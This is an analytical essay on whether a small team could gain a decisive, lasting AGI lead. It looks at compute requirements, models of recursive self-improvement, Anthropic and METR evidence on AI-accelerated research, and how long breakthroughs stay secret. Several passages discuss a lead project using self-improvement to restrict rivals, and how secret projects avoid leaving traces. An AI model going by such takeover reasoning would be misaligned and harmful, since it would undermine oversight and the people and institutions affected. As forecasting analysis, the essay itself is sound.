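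In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming GPU could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming people had already spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. He estimated that this would take no more than 10¹⁴ operations a second, based on the number of signals that pass between the brain's nerve cells. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second.

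A reader objected that the card only gets near this speed on dense arithmetic, in which nearly every number takes part in every step. Brain signals are sparse, so a chip that imitated them directly would spend much of its time fetching data. Memory could be a problem too. If each of 100 trillion synapses needed one byte, they would take up 100 terabytes, enough to fill about 4,200 of these cards. Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less learned information than that.

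Even if the reader is right, the conclusion about small teams hardly changes, because 4,200 cards at $2,000 each would cost about $8 million. A small organisation could afford the hardware even if Byrnes's estimate of how much is needed were a thousand times too low.

Byrnes's later claim about training is bolder. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that training an AGI from scratch would take about one gaming GPU, and a thousandth of the computing power companies used for language models in 2022. The two figures agree if the GPU runs for about a year. Byrnes expects training to take only a couple of weeks, and doing the same amount of computation in that time would take around 26 such GPUs.

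The table below compares this with actual training runs. The costs assume a team rents Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each.

| Training run or budget | Operations | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, larger model (2017) | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | $30 |
| One RTX 4090 for a year at full speed | 2.6 × 10²¹ | $4,000 |
| Google's PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $3.5 million |
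| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.6 million |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | $700 million |
| Budget limit of the third condition | 7 × 10²⁷ | $10 billion |

xAI said it used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs for Grok 4. The computing budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to a figure that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites. At that rate, a comparable run a year after Grok 4 would take 2 × 10²⁷ operations and cost about $3 billion. That is beyond most start-ups but still below the limit. A single large run therefore doesn't break the third condition. What can break it is the cost of all the experiments before the run, and of the data centres that serve customers afterwards. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on equipment.

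### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of how much a smaller group can do. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for about two months. It later reported that turning V3 into R1, its first widely known reasoning model, cost another $294,000.

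The report states that the $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs over its history. This is about 90 times the published figure, though DeepSeek also used the chips for other work.

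Even the higher amount is only a twentieth of the third condition's yearly limit, and the V3 report lists about 200 contributors. DeepSeek is good evidence that a group of this size can get close to the leading companies, but much weaker evidence that one could pass them, because R1 appeared four months after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked.

The computing power needed to reach an existing level of AI ability seems to be falling quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* concludes that it might fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. If it kept falling 20-fold a year, a team with 1/400 of the leader's computing power could reach today's best results in two years. At 2-fold a year, the team would need almost nine. Byrnes thinks small models improve so fast partly because developers train them on the output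 of larger ones. That helps followers a lot, but a team that wants to be first has no better model to train on.

### Few people with a lot of money

A company with very few employees can have a lot of capital. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to work directly on superintelligence without selling products along the way. By the spring of 2025, it had about 20 staff and had raised $3 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion. By the end of 2025 it had released no model. Thinking Machines Lab, another young company run by former OpenAI staff, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Its first product was a service for adapting other developers' models.

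Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this is enough money for research. He said that large companies have more computing power but use a lot of it to serve customers and spread the rest over many projects. He added that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. His argument is reasonable for finding an idea, though he has an obvious interest in making it. The company's silence is consistent with both a secret success and a lack of results, so it is very weak evidence for either.

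AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, make headcount an even poorer measure of a team's size. Suppose a team of 50 runs 10,000 agents day and night at $5 an hour each. This costs about $440 million a year, well below the limit, and the team might get as much done as a company with thousands of engineers. Its computing budget would then be a better measure of its size than its payroll. A small team could work through the many details that Hanson considers essential. But the large companies can use the same agents, probably in greater numbers and before anyone else. Byrnes expects language models to help researchers only in the way that better software tools always have.

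### Who gains most from a cheaper algorithm

A much better algorithm would reduce the computing power that AGI requires, so today's budgets don't rule out small teams. The usual reply is that a large laboratory could apply the same idea to far more chips.

How much that matters depends on how much the new algorithm improves with more computing power. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* expects an AI near the level of the best humans to gain about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for every tenfold increase in computing power. A laboratory with 200,000 GPUs has about 6,000 times as many as a team with 32, so its version would be about 4.5 standard deviations more able. That is more than the gap between an average person and someone whose ability is one in 10,000. If extra computing power stopped helping soon after human level, the laboratory would gain very little from its larger cluster.

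Past algorithmic improvements have favoured large laboratories. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than smaller ones, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past improvements to language models also gave larger gains at larger scale, and treats this as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the size of future gains. A brain-like algorithm might be an exception, but nobody has one to test.

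The large laboratory also needs to have the idea, which gives the small team an opportunity. Alexander thinks leading companies won't risk money on new approaches as long as language models keep improving with scale. If progress stalled, he expects them to spend a few months trying proposals they already had. Any leading laboratory willing to commit to one could then quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. So a small team's best chance is probably to finish while the large companies are still satisfied with their current approach.

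The team might not stay small. If its early results were impressive, investors would offer it money and it could soon have thousands of employees. The third condition would still hold if the team had done the decisive work while it was still small.

All three near misses in AI's recent history came from groups within the limits. AlphaGo Zero's paper had 17 authors and the transformer's had 8, while OpenAI credited well under 1,000 people for o1. But each group worked inside a company that was large or had billions of dollars in backing. If an advance met the first two conditions, the chance that a small group made it seems to be 50% to 80%, counting only the people and computing time that went into the advance. The chance that the group was an independent organisation below both limits is more like 10% to 25%. That chance would be higher if the advance came from a neglected idea that works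 on a few chips, and close to zero if the advance only appeared in the largest training runs.

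## Whether self-improvement would turn a small lead into a large one

An advance that puts a team a few months ahead falls far short of the first condition, but advocates of local foom expect such a lead to grow through self-improvement. The team would use its slightly better AI for AI research, get the next version sooner, and repeat the process. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every mental task could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But that depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Whether the explosion would stay inside one project also depends on who else can use the improvements.

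### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky calls the strength of this loop the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it puts its work into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, with *k* as the average number of new improvements that each improvement leads to.

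If *k* is below 1, the process fizzles out. For example, if an AI's gain equals the natural logarithm of the work it puts in, a thousand units of work bring a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises the total gain only to 6.915. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually, with many contributors. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If *k* is far above 1 and each round is short, the AI can improve enormously before anyone could build a new chip factory.

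The length of a round matters as much as *k*. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output of neutrons every two minutes. Doubling took that long because the reaction couldn't keep going without the 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, with the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

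Bostrom expresses a similar idea as a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from the system itself, its team or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further gain requires. If a project applies 100 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 20, the system gains five points a year. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the moment when the system starts to contribute most of its own improvement. After that, making the system smarter also increases optimization power, so growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises quickly enough to prevent it.

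### Two projects that share nothing

In a simple model of how self-improvement affects a lead, two projects start with abilities of 1.1 and 1.0. Each project's ability, *A*, grows according to d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*p*, and neither learns from the other. If optimization power equals *A*, recalcitrance equals *A*^(1 − *p*), which rises with ability when *p* is below 1 and falls when *p* is above 1.

| *p* | Time | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio | Lead in time |
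|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.02 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 0.091 |

The lead in time stays constant in every row, because the follower goes through the same stages a little later. The ratio of abilities changes because the same delay produces a larger ratio when growth is faster. With *p* = 2, a 10% advantage becomes elevenfold.

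With *p* = 2, the leader's ability in the equation becomes infinite at time 0.909, which is impossible in a real system. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real AI development happens in rounds, such as designing and training the next model. Ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds keep getting shorter without limit. Ord thinks it much more likely that rounds have a minimum length.

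The leader can still pull further ahead when every round takes the same amount of time. If each round adds *A*² to ability, the two projects reach about 19.7 million and 3.3 million after five rounds, a ratio of 6. A ceiling on ability would help the follower more, because it could catch up once the leader stopped improving. The leader would then have to use its advantage before the follower caught up.

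The size of a lead expressed as a ratio also depends on how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. An elevenfold lead on one scale could look small on another, but a lead measured in time, such as three months, is the same on both.

### What changes when the follower can learn

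If the follower also copies from the leader, its rate of improvement rises by *c*(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the leader's and follower's abilities and *c* is the speed of copying. With *p* = 1, any copying drives the ratio towards 1. With *p* = 2, the result depends on the speed of copying. At time 0.9, the ratio is 11 without copying, 2.3 if *c* = 2, about 1.10 if *c* = 5, and 1.001 if *c* = 10.

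The gap between the leader's ability, *A*, and the follower's, *B*, changes at a rate of (*A* + *B* − *c*)(*A* − *B*). It shrinks while *A* + *B* is less than *c*, then widens. So if the leader's growth is runaway, a follower that copies at a fixed speed *c* eventually falls further behind, unless the leader reaches a ceiling first. If better AI also makes copying faster, the follower may be able to keep up.

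Hanson's main objection is that the rest of the world is trying to innovate too, and he asks what would let one small project do it so much faster than everyone else combined. If better software makes it easier to write more software, that should help people outside the project nearly as much as those inside, which would give the project little advantage.

Suppose that in the model both projects use the best tools either has made, so that each grows in proportion to its own ability multiplied by the average of their abilities. Both grow explosively, and by time 0.9 each is about 18 times as able as at the start. But the leader is still 1.1 times as able as the other project, and its lead in time has fallen from about 0.09 to 0.005.

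Hanson adds that a secretive project gives up the income from selling its improvements, which it could spend on growing.

Yudkowsky agrees that sharing can keep a leader from pulling away. When he wrote his report in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that richer countries already had. Human ancestors, by contrast, pulled far ahead of chimpanzees, which received none of their genetic improvements. Whether a leading AI project would pull away depends on which of these cases AI projects resemble.

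He describes two extremes. In the local one, a few secretive projects have such different designs that they can't use one another's improvements. One of them finds the algorithm that raises *k* above 1, and most of its gains come late and suddenly, so a lead of seven days is enough to shut down or restrict its competitors. In the global one, many similar AIs trade improvements freely. Selling an innovation earns more than keeping it, just as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel than by keeping it to himself. Projects that fall behind then catch up, and no single project can grow explosively without the rest.

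Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected very high returns from self-improvement. In an example he admits he doesn't find plausible, a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence within five seconds, and other researchers are unlikely to find it in that time, however much they normally share. His reasoning is sound if returns are that high, so his argument depends almost entirely on measuring them. His other reason, the variety of AI designs, is much weaker now that most developers use transformers.

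### Estimates of the returns to software research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) reviews the evidence on returns. Chan and Winter wrote it with colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They ask what would happen if AI did all the work of AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

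Their answer depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which equals λ/β. Here λ measures how much faster progress gets with more researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement in software adds enough AI labour to more than offset the growing difficulty, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates to put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% ranges run from 0.38 to 3.2 overall, and two of the three include values below 1. The average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which correspond to *p* = 1.39 in the two-project model. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would then become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

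On that curve, a leader three months ahead starts with software about 1.5 times as efficient as its rival's. By the time the leader's pace of progress has risen tenfold, the same three-month lead makes its software 14 times as efficient as the rival's. With a one-month lead, the ratio rises from 1.16 to 3.3.

These figures probably overstate the returns. They come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips. The value of λ is also suspicious, because Ord's version of the model caps it at 1, since twice as many researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 1 and the same *r*, progress would take about two years to become ten times as fast. But most estimates leave out improvements to models after their main training, which makes them understate the returns.

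### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI systems doing research would need chips to test their ideas, just as human researchers do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments, having a thousand times as many AI researchers with the same chips would leave most of them waiting to run experiments.

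Whitfill and Wu tried to measure in 2025 how well research labor and computing power can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments may need to be nearly as large as those runs, because small ones can miss what matters in a large model. But researchers already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and better theory might let them predict more.

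Many past algorithmic improvements, including the transformer, worked better in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a limit set by the available computing power. AI researchers could then discover a much better algorithm and gain little from it until their company bought more chips.

Training time also limits how fast AI can improve itself. The largest training runs can last three months or more, which allows at most about four complete rounds a year. A company can improve an existing model while a new one trains, but nobody knows how much better it can get this way.

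Progress could also spurt and then stall, because improving only some steps of development brings a limited gain, as with Hanson's modules. If AI can improve only one of two steps that each account for half the cost of development, overall efficiency can at most double.

Cunningham and colleagues combine these considerations to test whether progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

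Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model of February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Claude, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. The researchers think the staff overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower, but they also expect the effect per point to rise as models improve.

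### Evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most companies about AI doing AI research. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measure, the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

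Neither figure shows how fast the models are improving. Code can be long without being useful, and AI may take over the easiest quarter of the work first. Anthropic has therefore set a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models hadn't reached the threshold.

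That conclusion didn't last long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's broader judgement that the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times.

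METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and credited AI with perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the 80% is uncertain, and that AI by itself couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

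In early November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. The evidence suggests that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled and that AI is probably the main reason.

Doubling the pace of AI progress doesn't mean that self-improvement can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone notices faster progress. If every speed-up leads to another half as large, the total effect is twice the first speed-up (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and then the acceleration ends.

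Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these reports are even roughly accurate, most of the gain on individual tasks doesn't carry over to the company's overall progress. Yet Cunningham and colleagues' test would also require a doubling between the two models if the newer one scored about 4.5 points higher. The loop could therefore be close to the threshold now, although their test concerns research as a whole, not workers' impressions of their own output.

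METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop AI progress from speeding up over the next year. A stronger self-improvement loop is therefore a serious possibility, even if today's isn't self-sustaining.

### Fast growth in one project or in many

All this is much better evidence for fast growth than for growth in one place, because Anthropic isn't the only company with such a loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If each company gets about the same benefit from its own AI, they are like the two projects that share nothing, and the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time.

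If progress sped up, a company's lead in ability would still widen, even if its lead in time stayed the same. On an index like Epoch AI's, a three-month lead is worth 3.5 points when ability grows by 14 points a year, and 7 points when it grows by 28. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power this way.

The best evidence for local foom is that Anthropic uses models it hasn't released. METR found that three internal models, trained between July and October 2026, accounted for much of the acceleration. Hanson's objection assumes that the rest of the world can use tools about as good as the project's own. That isn't true when a company keeps its best model for AI research to itself, at least until its rivals build one as good or the company starts selling it.

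A small independent team would benefit less from self-improvement than a large company, which could run more AI systems as researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if today's systems became as good as expert researchers without costing more to run, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million people, give or take a factor of ten. A team with a thousandth of that computing power would have the equivalent of about 20,000 researchers, more than any leading AI company employs today.

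Faster AI research also might not help with most other work, where results are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked skills than across a broad range. An AI that became very good at making algorithms efficient could widen its lead in mathematics and programming and still fail the second condition.

Self-improvement makes the first condition easier to meet. An advance like o1, worth about two years of progress, could reach three if its discoverers used it to work 1.5 times as fast as everyone else before their rivals caught up. A threefold speedup across the whole field wouldn't count, because the advance is measured against how far the field would otherwise have come. Doubling the earlier range to between 1% and 4% a year seems reasonable, or 18% to 56% over twenty years. Most of the increase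 is in the probability that a large company does it, since the computing time needed to run AIs as researchers counts towards the third condition's budget limit. The estimate for small teams should rise much less, unless AGI turns out to need as few chips as Byrnes expects.

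## How long a team could keep a breakthrough to itself

Self-improvement widens a team's lead only while the team is ahead. The fourth condition requires a lead of at least a year, or a shorter one that the team uses to stop its rivals. For a very large advance, the length of the lead depends mostly on how soon someone else gets the decisive idea.

### How ideas get out

An idea can reach a rival in at least six ways, which save the rival very different amounts of work.

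| Channel | What the rival gets | What the rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The method, usually with evidence that it works | Fill in missing details and pay for the training |
| Staff who leave | Practical knowledge, including which attempts failed | Rebuild the code and data |
| A product's outputs | Examples for training an imitation | Train a model of its own, and find another way to get ahead |
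| Theft | Code, or the finished model | Learn how to make the next version |
| Independent discovery | Full understanding of the idea | Nothing more than the first team had to do |
| News that something is possible | A reason to look, and some idea of where | Find the method |

Few papers describe failed experiments, so documents are a poor substitute for staff. Staff can also leave in large numbers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, according to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023).

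A small team has fewer people who could take its idea to a rival. If each member has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, a team of 20 has a 36% chance that nobody does, while a team of 200 has almost no chance. But even small teams lose key people. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta about a year after the company started.

A thief could copy a trillion-parameter model in under three hours, assuming one byte per parameter (a terabyte in total) and a transfer rate of 100 megabytes a second. The thief would have the current model but might not know how to build a better one. If the original team were improving its system every few weeks, the stolen copy would soon be out of date.

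Even the news that something works can be worth a lot. Suppose a company thinks an idea has a 5% chance of working, and a proper test costs $100 million. The test is worth paying for only if success would bring in at least $2 billion. Once a competitor has shown that the idea works, the required payoff falls to about $100 million, and many more companies will try.

A team can lose its lead without a leak if others make the same discovery independently. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found a version of the RSA encryption method in 1973, and three academics in the United States discovered it independently in 1977. GCHQ's lead lasted only four years, even though it kept Cocks's work secret until 1997.

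How long a team can keep a breakthrough to itself depends heavily on how many rivals are looking for the same thing. Suppose each rival would take *T* years on average to find the idea, with an equal chance of success every day. With *n* independent rivals, the first team has a probability of e^(−*n*/*T*) of keeping the idea to itself for a year. If *T* is two years, that is 61% with one rival and 8% with five. Christiano's argument about crowded fields therefore applies to how long a team can keep an idea to itself as well as to the size of jumps.

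### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's reasoning models are the best recent test, because they were a large advance and OpenAI tried to keep some of the method secret. The main dates are these:

- 23 November 2023: Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini.
- 20 November 2024: DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, 69 days later.
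- 17 December 2024: OpenAI made the full o1 available to developers.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, with its weights (the model's parameters) and a paper on the method.

The first reports contained very little that a rival could use. Fortune (2023) wrote that after Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email. The system reportedly did well on basic mathematical tests, which suggested some ability to reason. Neither report linked Q* to o1, which didn't exist yet. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and was using it to work on reasoning.

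OpenAI gave rivals much more information when it announced o1. It wrote that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. But it didn't publish the training method or the amount of computing power. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full version. Hiding it made the method harder to copy from the model's outputs.

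DeepSeek therefore had to work out what to reward and how to keep the training stable. It reports that it tried scoring each step of an answer and searching through a tree of possible steps, but could not get either method to work well. A simpler method worked, in which DeepSeek gave its existing V3 model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct results in the right format. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers were hard to read, so DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples before the reinforcement learning and more training afterwards. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for o1.

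OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but said V3's web training data could have included text from those models. Either way, OpenAI had not shown users its models' full reasoning, so DeepSeek probably worked out most of the method through its own experiments.

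OpenAI's lead was 130 days counting from its first release to R1, or almost 14 months counting from the first press reports. The shorter figure shows how fast a rival can follow once a product is on sale. The longer one is closer to the lead a silent team could hope for, but it is an overestimate, because the 2023 system could do only basic mathematics and was much less capable than o1. R1 also shows that keeping the details secret doesn't help for long when the core method is simple. This is a problem for the local foom hypothesis, since Byrnes and Yudkowsky expect the decisive idea to be simple too.

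### How long leads last now

Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place on its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks. Before them, GPT-4 led for 352 days, just short of the year that the fourth condition requires. The longest lead since then was o1's, at 98 days.

These figures understate how long a company led, because its new model can overtake its own older one. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 held first place for a total of 194 days, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them. OpenAI led again for seven months, from the release of o3 in April 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro in November. But many of these leads were tiny, since Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change at the top. In June 2026, 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it, a difference far smaller than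 the uncertainty in either score.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long it takes for an ability to become available to everyone. Epoch AI found that the best ones trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Other comparisons give somewhat longer lags:

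| Comparison | Average or estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Open models, general ability, early 2026 | 4 months |
| The same, if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher | 6 months |
| Open models, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months |

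The cyber and furniture figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. According to Epoch AI, the gap between Chinese and American models has ranged from four to 14 months, so one country can lead another by more than a year.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on longer ones, which put it four to seven months behind. The institute's earlier internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

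The true lead may be longer than the usual four-month figure. Epoch AI's main test counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data, which favors open models. The average gap in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the current rate of 14 points a year. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. And leading companies don't always release their best models.

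A more basic problem with all these lags is that the followers could see what they were following. DeepSeek knew from o1's release that the method worked, and many developers train on the outputs of better models. Followers might have needed much longer if the leader had shown nothing. On the other hand, a leading company's nearest rival is usually another closed company rather than an open model, and is often only weeks behind.

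### What outsiders can still see

Companies have become less open about how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data and computing power. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, while Google's, Anthropic's and Amazon's each fell by two to six.

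Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues included different companies and revised the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that they made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and computing power are among the topics companies disclose least about, and information about both would help a rival copy a model. Much of the rest of the index covers matters such as usage policies, which have little to do with keeping a breakthrough exclusive.

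Companies also use some models before the public can. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how selected partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws before its public release. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported results from AI Co-Mathematician, which Epoch AI's data lists as unreleased and without a score on the index. The internal models that METR examined at Anthropic are a stronger example, because competitors had no access to them.

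The public record can therefore understate a lead considerably. The true lead equals the gap between the two releases, plus the time the leader kept its model internal, minus the time the follower did the same. If two companies release similar models two months apart, but the first had used its model internally for six months and the second for only one, the real lead was seven months. Nobody outside the companies can calculate this reliably. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Claude 3 Opus came out 18 months after that training ended, but Anthropic must also have finished its model some time before releasing it, so the real lead was shorter.

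Some effects of a breakthrough are hard to hide. After Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. A team that used a secret system widely would probably leave similar traces in markets, patents or computer security. Large purchases of chips and electricity would also attract attention. But a team like the one Byrnes describes, with a few dozen chips and no customers, might leave no trace until it acted.

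Researchers can also give away a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that their governments must be working on a bomb.

### What secrecy costs

The most obvious cost of complete secrecy is lost revenue. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would last three years at $1 billion a year, while some competitors can keep spending indefinitely because they sell their models. Investors may fund more years of secrecy, but only if someone shows them enough to persuade them, which creates another possible leak.

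Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, told Epoch AI that innovators may need a temporary monopoly to recover the cost of their work. He thinks AI developers have little such protection, since a competitor quickly makes a better model and customers switch. If he is right, companies have a strong incentive to hide more, which fits the drop in disclosure. They can also sell access to a model without revealing its weights or training method, but rivals can then see what the model can do and train on its answers.

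Hanson's comparison with a closed nation is less convincing for outside ideas. Such a nation stops imports as well as exports, but a secretive team can read every public paper and download every open tool while publishing nothing. It only has to avoid tools that would expose its work. If it doesn't trust an outside company with its code, for example, it can run an open-weight model on its own machines. On recent figures, those models are about four to seven months behind the best.

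The lack of outside criticism may do a secretive team more harm. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for balancing model size against training data, which led developers to build models that were too large for their data. DeepMind's Chinchilla work later corrected the rule. If OpenAI had kept its rule secret, DeepMind might still have found the better one, but nobody would have known to tell OpenAI about its mistake.

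Advocates of local foom can reply that a team whose AI systems could do research well would need less outside help. It could run thousands of these systems to build tools, repeat experiments and look for errors, without hiring people who might later leave. Trammell offers some support for this. He thinks large human projects are hard to divide because people communicate slowly and each understands only part of the work, and that larger AI systems could do more of it within a single mind.

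The reply is weaker for criticism than for labour, because copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistakes. If each of five independent reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing an error, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If all five overlook the same things, the chance stays at 50%. The team could reduce this problem by training its systems in different ways, at extra cost. Learning from its own failures could also replace some outside advice, but current AI doesn't seem to be good at that. By July 2026, Epoch AI had found little evidence that models learn from experience on EBR-bench, a test in which they play a complex board game repeatedly.

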